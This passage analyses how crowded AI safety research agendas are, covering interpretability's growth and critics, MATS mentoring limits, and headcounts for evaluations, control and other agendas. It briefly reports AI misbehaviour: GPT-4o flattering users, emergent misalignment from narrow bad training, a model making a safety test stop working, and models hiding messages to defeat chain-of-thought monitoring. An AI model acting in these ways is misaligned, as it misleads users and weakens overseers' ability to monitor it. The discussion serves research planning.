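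Other commenters shared Segerie's pessimism. One wrote that if you replace part of a model with the researchers' explanation of it, the result typically performs worse than a far smaller model, even when the researchers chose the part themselves. The commenter's example was the curve circuit, which explained about half of the loss. The commenter guessed that this was less than a tenth of the information, because the first half is by far the easiest to explain.

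The most useful criticism was that Segerie hadn't made much of a case for the alternatives. One commenter thought people worked on interpretability mainly because nothing else looked as promising to them, and that a convincing case for other directions would do more to change what they worked on. Segerie conceded that he hadn't argued for the governance and coordination work he preferred.

He later reviewed his essay and became more optimistic about what interpretability could achieve, mainly because of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and methods for steering models through their activations. He also decided he had probably been wrong about the danger of publishing the research. But he stood by his view of the priorities, and was glad that ARENA and MATS now taught a wider range of subjects. DeepMind's tests of SAEs have since weakened one of his two main reasons for optimism.

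### How much would a wrong share matter?

If returns are logarithmic, the best split gives each agenda a share of the researchers equal to its share of the total promise (its k divided by the sum of every agenda's k). Interpretability had about a fifth of the staff on McAleese's list of technical AI safety organisations, which would be the right share if it had about a fifth of the promise.

Suppose a critic thinks it accounts for only a tenth, and that the other agendas divide their own people sensibly. The value of one more person, in units of the total promise divided by the total staff, is then:

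- in interpretability: 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5
- elsewhere: 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125

A newcomer would do 2.25 times as much good on another agenda. But moving half of the interpretability researchers to other agendas to reach the ideal split would add only as much value as growing the whole workforce by about 4%, or 23 people on a list of 620. Overinvestment on this scale gives an undecided person a strong reason to choose another agenda, but it is a fairly weak reason to persuade trained researchers to switch, since they would lose some of their skills.

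### Dan Hendrycks's case for cutting back

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott went further in May 2025. In an AI Frontiers essay, they called for the field to get fewer resources and for strategists to assume that it would not succeed.

They compared a neural network to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, which is a billionfold compression. If that much compression lost little, the model could probably have been far smaller. An explanation that short would have to leave out unusual cases, where accidents often begin.

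They also thought the field's record was poor. In 2021 researchers found a pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an older language model, but the pattern vanished when they used another set of sentences. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that a model with 70 billion parameters used for one task. Those components worked less well when the team slightly changed the format of the questions.

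The compression argument is a strong objection to trying to explain a whole model, but a much weaker one to diagnosis, because an investigator may need only one fact about the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, a single direction was enough to show that a safety test had stopped working.

The list of failures is also broader than the field, since it includes saliency maps. AI Frontiers recommends representation engineering instead, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour. This also involves studying a network's internals, and it closely resembles what Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. Hendrycks has worked on representation engineering, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. Much of his case is for moving people from circuits to larger patterns, which is close to what DeepMind's team decided to do later that year.

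### The case that it is still neglected

Neel Nanda told newcomers in September 2025 that 99% of machine learning researchers neglect the field. His figure is about right. Five leading conferences accepted 19,800 papers in 2025, and an estimated 200 of them, or 1%, were about mechanistic interpretability. That estimate allows for papers that a keyword search misses.

However, the 99% figure is little help in judging what another beginner would add, because a million researchers in other areas don't make the field less crowded for someone who needs a supervisor. The figure is more useful to a university choosing which kind of professor to hire, or to an established researcher who could move from a much larger specialty.

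In his 2025 essay, Amodei argued instead that it was "an ideal time to join the field" because circuit tracing had opened up many directions at once. In other words, he thought the number of good problems was growing faster than the number of people to work on them. He also thought academics could study many of these problems without large amounts of computing power, and he wanted many more of them to do so. Anthropic soon released free circuit-tracing tools, which made such work more feasible for outsiders.

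Potts (2025), a Stanford academic, defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, written for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised about the field's next five years. He wanted more of his "smartest colleagues" to join and was surprised at how readily others dismissed the work. He noted that neural networks and computer text generation had also once been unfashionable, and he was wary of steering people away from a subject that might turn out to matter.

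Potts disputed the claim that networks are too complex to understand. He argued that people built them and can inspect them completely, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. He also thought interpretability had already improved AI models. In 2013, for example, two researchers used a new way of visualising a network to design a better image classifier. The discovery of induction heads also led to better versions of an alternative to the transformer, an effect Segerie had cited as a danger.

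Potts conceded that interpretability had not yet come close to making AI safer. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as Potts knew, nobody had used a circuit or a feature to find the cause. He wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expected such tests to fail eventually.

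He even advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety", so his case for more people rests mostly on advancing science and improving models. A funder who cares only about preventing a catastrophe could accept almost all of it and still think interpretability gets enough of the safety budget.

### Too many beginners, too few supervisors

The evidence of crowding is clearest for people at the start of their careers. In late 2025 MATS Research, the organisation behind the training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety. The interviewees described many talented juniors and few senior people able to supervise them. Even organisations with money to spend couldn't hire many beginners, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few well.

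Employers therefore looked for people who needed little supervision. They relied heavily on references from trusted researchers who had worked with the candidate, and gave these more weight than publications or interviews. This made it hard for outsiders to get started, because they needed a job or fellowship to earn the reference that would get them one. Leading AI companies also had engineering roles in safety, but they filled many of these from their existing staff.

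The interviews covered all of technical AI safety and some policy work, and MATS Research presents them as impressions, not as a statistical survey. MATS also has an interest in concluding that training programmes matter. But the main finding is to be expected in any field growing this fast. If a field grows by 65% a year, people who were in it three years ago make up at most 1/1.65³, or 22%, of its current workforce. That leaves about three and a half less experienced people for each person with three years in the field. At 20% annual growth, the experienced share could be as high as 58%. The shortage of mentors would therefore ease by itself if growth slowed, though newcomers with experience from related fields can ease it sooner.

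In an invented example, ten seniors can each supervise two juniors, and 60 juniors want the 20 places. An extra junior only changes who gets a place, while an extra senior does her own research and creates two more places. The field is then crowded for juniors and badly short of seniors, so a single estimate of marginal return for both would be misleading. The shortage of seniors also strengthens the case for recruiting the established academics Potts had in mind, because some of them already know how to run a research group.

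MATS's own figures complicate the story a little.

| MATS cohort, all subjects | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026, as announced | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The number of mentors rose by 75% in a year, while the number of fellows rose by only 22%. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that 115 people applied to be mentors, twice as many as took part. Some of the others may have been too inexperienced or may have withdrawn, but a lack of willing mentors can't be the only limit on the programme's size. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a summer's collaboration, with an extension of six months or more for some fellows. Mentoring a fellow for a summer is a much smaller commitment than employing a junior researcher for years, which may be why MATS finds mentors more easily than employers do.

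Money is another limit. MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing power, along with housing, food and travel. For 120 fellows, the stipends and computing alone would cost about $5.2 million.

MATS already had almost seven applicants for each place in the winter of 2023–24, so an applicant who only just got in probably displaced someone nearly as good. Prospects seem good for those who do get in. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, so the worst bottleneck is probably getting a place.

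MATS Research's interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which would let employers assess four or five times as many candidates as longer fellowships do. They also suggested a standard evaluation from each fellow's mentor, which would make fellows easier to compare. These changes would help employers find good people they now overlook, but if the number of supervisors stays the same, most of the benefit will come from better hiring choices rather than more jobs.

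### Busy topics and quiet ones

Crowding also varies widely by topic, which a count of the whole field doesn't show. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists questions about methods, applications and the field's place in society, but not how many people are working on each. Nanda, one of its co-authors, has warned newcomers not to defer to it too much, because opinionated researchers wrote their own sections and often disagreed.

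When he gave advice in September 2025, he thought the field had fads, in which a line of research becomes popular for a year or so, makes some progress and runs into its limits. Newcomers often join just as it reaches those limits, because they learn about the topic from papers that are already old.

| Topic | Nanda's view in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Small networks trained on tasks such as modular addition | A past fad; the main point is settled |
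| Circuits made of attention heads and layers | A past fad; finding another circuit is no longer enough |
| Small improvements to SAEs | The tail end of a fad |
| Circuit tracing with transcoders | Still open |
| Odd behaviour in current models | Promising, with some early successes |
| AI agents that do interpretability research | Promising |
| Models that reason before answering | Neglected |

This is one researcher's opinion, and he said he might be wrong. But it deserves some weight, because he counted his own best-known paper and SAE work he took part in among the fads. Circuit papers show how a topic can become crowded. In 2022, finding the circuit for a simple task in GPT-2 was news. By 2025, so many people had done something similar that Nanda wanted new circuits to reveal something deeper about the model.

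If two topics are equally promising but 60 people work on one and five on the other, a newcomer gets twelve times the return on the smaller topic under the k/N model. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published a good headcount by topic. The difference may not last, because the field was still growing quickly in 2026, and a topic that a famous researcher called neglected in 2025 may already be crowded.

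Evaluation seems to have been understaffed for longer. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue that new methods are not the field's greatest need. They want researchers to judge a result by whether it helps someone outside interpretability make a decision or change something. The group includes Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who wrote the history of the field's two communities, so the criticism comes partly from within the field.

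Some people worry that the field will now overcorrect. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the shift towards projects with a measurable use. One argument in the discussion there is that requiring every method to beat a simpler alternative that ignores the model's internals will select for work that passes that test, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. If enough people take DeepMind's advice to pursue practical goals, basic research could become the less crowded area within a few years, though DeepMind's opposite worry seems more plausible for now.

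### What AI agents do to the headcount

All of these figures count people, but AI agents now do some of the work. In the logarithmic model, this doesn't change how much a newcomer adds if they use agents as well as everyone else does. Suppose agents let each of 120 researchers do the work of four. The field then has the labour of 480 researchers without agents, so a unit of work is worth k/480. A newcomer who can also do the work of four adds 4 × k/480 = k/120, the same as without agents.

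Someone who can't use agents well, or who only does work that an agent would have done anyway, adds just k/480. Agents can therefore make a field much more crowded for some people without changing the return to others.

The interviews by MATS Research suggest that beginners lose out. Senior engineers got much more from AI tools because they could recognise badly designed code, whereas juniors often accepted it and produced work that somebody had to rewrite. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. In late 2025 they mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing agenda, but most of the technical organisations expected people who can start a new line of research to become more valuable within two years.

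These forecasts come from a small group, and MATS Research hadn't formally checked how accurate its 2024 report on the same subject had been. Nanda's experience was also more encouraging. He found his MATS scholars of early 2025 strikingly better than those of six months before, and attributed much of the improvement to better language models. But those scholars had a mentor to catch their mistakes, and a beginner without one may work faster with language models but leave mistakes uncorrected.

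Headcount would become a poor measure of crowding if agents could do research with almost no supervision. If a company added agents equal to 600 researchers to a field of 120 people, one more person working without agents would add k/720, a sixth of what she would have added before. A staff count would not show the change, and the company could make it in a week by renting more computers.

Interpretability is a likely place for this to happen early, because experiments on small models need little compute and finish quickly. By September 2025, Nanda reported, simple agents could already solve some auditing games. But someone had planted the answers in those games, which made it easy to check whether an agent had found them. In ordinary research nobody knows the answer beforehand, and an experienced researcher has to work out whether a result is real. Until agents can check their own work reliably,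 each one adds work for experienced researchers, who are already in short supply.

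## How fast do other AI safety agendas fill up?

In September 2025, McAleese's list of AI safety organisations had 100 staff under evaluations, all at three organisations founded in 2023. It had eight under agent foundations, a line of research more than ten years old. Interpretability had 122, and people ask how it grew because it is one of the agendas that filled up. A newcomer therefore can't infer from its history how fast agendas usually grow, or whether most grow at all.

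An annual series of reviews that began in 2023 gives rough headcounts for other agendas. The reviewers weren't specialists in most of the subjects and used only public information. They spent about an hour on each entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and about two hours on each in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Many of the estimates are ranges such as 10–50 or 10–100, so they can distinguish a field of five people from one of a hundred, but not one of 30 from one of 50.

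### Evaluations

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has 50 of the 100 staff. METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, has 31, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, has 19.

The work is slightly older than these organisations. METR began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a project at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). In 2023, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* estimated that 13 people worked on evaluations at ARC and about 50 elsewhere. A year later the estimate was "100+". Evaluations therefore took about two and a half years to reach 100 people. It could have been as little as one and a half years if the 2023 estimate missed many people, or three and a half if only McAleese's three organisations count.

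The figure of 100 is approximate. It may include people who don't work on evaluations, since Apollo also had an interpretability team and the AI Security Institute does other kinds of safety research, but it leaves out everyone who runs evaluations inside an AI company. *Methodology*, the notes to the 2025 review, explains that the subject had grown so much by late 2025 that the reviewers gave it its own section. The low estimates for the section's twelve entries add up to 361 people, but the same person can appear in several entries, so the true number is probably a good deal lower.

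### Agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations use mathematics and philosophy to work out what it means for a system to have goals, make decisions or trust a modified version of itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was their main employer. McAleese lists its technical programme, which had ten staff, as closed in 2024. The three remaining organisations have five, two and one staff.

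Closing one programme cut the paid staff from about 18 to eight. On the k/N model, a newcomer to a field of eight adds more than twice as much as one to a field of 18, provided the problem is as promising as before. But MIRI's researchers knew the work as well as anyone, and their departure is some evidence that k is lower. MIRI turned to policy largely because it thought technical research was unlikely to succeed in time. Someone who expects powerful AI later than MIRI does could reasonably give its departure less weight.

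The rest of AI safety theory is small too. The 2025 review's estimates for the other theoretical agendas add up to 14 people at the low end and 73 at the high end. This leaves out agent foundations, for which the review has no estimate.

### Newer agendas

Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading a reasoning model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. In 2022, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* described a forerunner as roughly one person's summer project, though others were also working on it. The 2024 review listed one full-time worker under a closely related entry on keeping such reasoning honest. The 2025 estimate for chain-of-thought monitoring was 10–100 full-time workers, with funding from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

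Part of that jump comes from a change of category, because the 2024 entry covered only one proposal for designing the models. The rest is more plausible, since reasoning models went on sale only in September 2024 and there was much less to monitor before then. McAleese lists just one organisation under the topic, founded in 2025 with four staff, so most of the work must happen inside organisations he lists under other topics.

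Research on emergent misalignment grew even faster. In early 2025, researchers reported that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. By November, the reviewers had counted 17 papers on the effect and estimated that 10–50 people were working on it.

AI control has grown more slowly, at least by published headcounts. McAleese lists Redwood Research, founded in 2021, with ten staff and Luthien, founded in 2024, with one. The reviewers estimated that nine people worked on control in 2024 and 5–50 in 2025. Redwood worked on interpretability first, so its founding date makes the control agenda look older than it is.

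### Years to a hundred workers

For the agendas that haven't reached 100 people, the table is based on the assumption that headcount doubles every year from late 2025, which is probably faster than interpretability grew. The starting headcount is the middle of the reviewers' range on a logarithmic scale (32 for a range of 10–100), except for control, where it is McAleese's figure of 11.

| Agenda | First named work | Years to about 100 people | Plausible range |
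|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 2022 | 2.5 | 1.5–3.5 |
| Interpretability, counted from circuits | 2020 | 4.5 | 4–6 |
| Emergent misalignment | 2025 | 3, projected | 2–4 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 2022 | 5, projected | 3–7 |
| Control, counted from Redwood's founding | 2021 | 7.5, projected | 5.5–9 |
| Agent foundations | mid-2010s | not reached | more than 10 |

The ranges for the projected rows cover only uncertainty about today's headcount, but uncertainty about growth matters more. In McAleese's model, technical AI safety as a whole grows 21% a year, and the reviewers independently estimated around 20%. If control grew 21% a year, it would need almost 12 more years to reach 100 people, instead of about three.

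Starting dates are also hard to pin down. Counting interpretability from the first pictures of neurons in 2017 adds more than two years to the time it took to reach 100 people. But evaluations reached 100 people faster on any reasonable choice of dates, so interpretability was not the fastest agenda to reach that size.

No headcount by agenda seems to exist for 2026, but counts of conference papers cover part of that year. A language model classified every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 by its title and abstract, and labelled 2,328 as AI safety. ICLR and ICML alone had 999 of these in 2026, compared with 744 at all three conferences in 2025.

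Counting papers gives a very different ranking from counting staff. Over the whole period, 657 papers were about interpretability and only 55 about evaluating dangerous capabilities. There were about five papers for each interpretability worker on McAleese's list, and about one for every two evaluation workers. People who evaluate models often publish reports instead of conference papers. Interpretability also has many academics who aren't on the list. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text was available had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. So evaluations may be nearly as crowded as interpretability for someone looking for a job, but much less crowded for someone looking for a topic with few publications.

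### An agenda picked because it grew

Suppose 70 agendas start with ten people each, and every year each has an even chance of doubling or staying the same size. After five years, a typical agenda has grown four- or eightfold, while about two of the 70 have doubled every year and reached 320 people. Someone who studies only those two will conclude that agendas double annually, and may well credit an inspiring founder or a good set of tutorials. But all 70 had the same prospects, and those two grew faster by chance.

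Real agendas do differ in their prospects, but the example shows that luck can produce much of a success story. The 2025 review covers about 70 agendas. Only five of them (7%) have an estimate that starts at 100 or more: reverse engineering of networks, capability evaluations, red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses), safeguards that companies run alongside a model, and training that makes a model's answers more acceptable to people. The share depends on how finely the reviewers divided the field, and they changed their categories in 2025, but most agendas are clearly small.

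Even the 7% probably overstates a new agenda's chances, because the main list leaves out agendas that have died. One of the reviewers wrote in 2023 that the live agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field. A newcomer who chose an existing agenda in 2018 would most likely have chosen one that later faded.

### Can anyone see growth coming?

Khanbayov and Kurban tested whether a topic's early publication record shows that a surge is on the way. They took the 223 topics with at least ten papers at the five leading AI conferences in 2022, and flagged a topic if it met four conditions:

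- It had first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- Its count had grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It had appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers a year.

They then checked which topics at least tripled, meaning the highest annual count from 2023 to 2025 was at least three times the 2022 count.

| | Tripled | Did not triple |
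|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

Of the 71 flagged topics, 27% tripled, compared with 13.5% of all topics and 7% of unflagged topics. The flag therefore helped predict which topics would triple, although with only 71 cases the true rate for flagged topics could be from about 18% to 38%. Most flagged topics did not triple. Federated learning, in which many devices train a model without sharing their data, met all four conditions but peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 level.

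The five conferences together accepted about 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so federated learning roughly kept its peak share. For the same reason, a topic could triple its paper count over those years while its share of all papers rose by only about a third.

The test missed interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold, because the word was already in use before 2020 and the topic therefore didn't count as new. This is a problem for anyone choosing a field, because an old subject can revive when somebody finds a better method or when models that people want to understand become popular. The narrower label, mechanistic interpretability, had only 13 papers in 2023 and was probably too small in 2022 to be included in the test.

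The results may also overstate how well the method works. Khanbayov and Kurban set their thresholds using data up to 2021, but they drew the four conditions from five past successes, including large language models and 3D Gaussian splatting (a way of building three-dimensional scenes), which both took off after 2022. The choice of conditions therefore drew on some of the years that the test was meant to predict. They describe the flag as a screening tool and say that it needs to be tested on future years.

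The total size of a field may be easier to predict than the size of a single agenda, because faster-than-expected growth in some agendas can offset slower growth in others. McAleese's 2022 model implied 484 people in technical AI safety in 2025, 22% below his later count of 620. However, a forecast for the whole field doesn't help someone choose between agendas.

### What this means for someone entering early

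Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that researchers choose topics that pass tests like theirs. At the measured rate, someone who followed this advice would have to try nearly four topics, on average, to find one that tripled. At two years per topic, that would take more than seven years.

The flag also tends to come late for this purpose, because a topic gets it only after growing 2.5-fold in a single year. Mechanistic interpretability is one of the 126 topics that Khanbayov and Kurban flagged using data from 2025. By then, a newcomer's marginal return under the k/N model had fallen to roughly a tenth of its 2020 level.

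But a newcomer who cares about her own contribution doesn't need the field to grow. Three years of work in a field that stays at ten people are worth 0.3k, compared with the 0.126k calculated earlier for a field that doubles every year. Growth dilutes her work, although it may also bring her seniority and recruits.

The best reason to want a field to grow is that growth can be a sign of a high k, because other people have looked at the problem and found it worth their time. It is a weak sign, since people also follow fashions and salaries. Most newcomers considering a small field would do better to ask whether its problem matters and can be solved than whether the field is about to boom. They can also look for evidence on the first question by reading the work and trying a small project.

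### What seems to speed crowding

Judging from interpretability's history, four conditions could make an agenda fill up quickly: low barriers to entry, results that outsiders can see, employers or governments with a reason to fund the work, and good teaching material. Interpretability had all four to some degree, so its growth can't be used to tell which of them mattered, and agendas that stayed small are a better test.

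An AI safety agenda can be easy to enter and produce visible results without attracting many researchers. One agenda the reviewers list is model psychopathology, the study of strange quirks in language models. One such quirk is the glitch token, a rare piece of text that makes a model respond bizarrely. Another is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" can fail to work out that B is A. Anyone with access to a chatbot can look for such quirks, and the results are striking, yet the 2025 estimate was that only 5–20 people worked on the agenda.

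Emergent misalignment had the same two advantages and grew much faster. This may be because it looked like a warning about how a company's own training could go wrong, which gave AI companies and safety funders a reason to pay for more work. That explanation is easy to construct after the fact, and two cases are weak evidence for it.

Good teaching material doesn't seem to be enough to draw many people into a difficult subject. Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of learning agents had introductory lectures by 2024, but an estimated three people worked on it in both 2024 and 2025. The mathematics takes a long time to learn even with lectures. Timaeus, which studies how structure develops inside a network during training, had exercises for newcomers but only eight staff in 2025.

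An agenda also doesn't always need good teaching material to grow. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists a starter guide and a reading list for evaluations among that year's publications. By then, about 60 people already worked in the field. Evaluators could also use ordinary software skills, so they may have needed a course less than people studying circuits did.

Demand from companies and governments is the explanation that best fits the large agendas. Of the five agendas with at least 100 people, four do work that companies need before they can release a model or that governments want done on models. In 2024, an estimated 1,000 or more people worked on training models to give more acceptable answers. Arb Research's 2025 estimate was over 500, but both figures are minimums, so the lower one doesn't necessarily mean that anyone left. Only the reverse engineering of networks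 reached 100 people mainly because it was expected to be useful later.

Governance work shows the same pattern. McAleese estimated that about 100 people worked on non-technical AI safety in 2022 and 489 in 2025. Of the 489, 85 work at three government bodies founded in 2023 or 2024 in Britain, the United States and the European Union. The fivefold rise is probably exaggerated, because about 290 of the 2025 staff work at organisations that already existed in 2022, and those organisations are unlikely to have all tripled in size. His earlier count must have missed some of them.

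Government funding doesn't always attract many researchers, though. Guaranteed-safe AI aims to build systems with a mathematical proof that they meet a safety specification. It had more than $10 million in publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024, some of it from the British government. An estimated 10–50 people worked on it in 2024 and 10–100 in 2025. The field may have grown, but it has far fewer people than evaluations, which also had government backing. Few people can do the formal mathematics, whereas the AI Security Institute could hire engineers and scientists from many other fields.

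Popular agendas can also contain neglected topics. Within evaluations, only 1–10 people were testing whether models hide messages in ordinary-looking text, though such messages could defeat chain-of-thought monitoring. A newcomer put off by the number of people in evaluations could have worked on this topic instead.

Demand and headcount are linked partly by definition, because a list of paid staff can't grow unless somebody pays them. Demand is a useful warning only if it is visible before the staff arrive, which it sometimes is. Britain set up its institute in 2023, when an estimated 63 or so people worked on evaluations, and the institute alone later employed 50. Anthropic made interpretability a priority in 2021, when the field had not many more than ten people. A new employer's hiring plans may therefore give an earlier signal than conference papers. But both examples come from agendas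 that grew, and nobody has counted the new institutes and company teams that never attracted anyone else to their subject.
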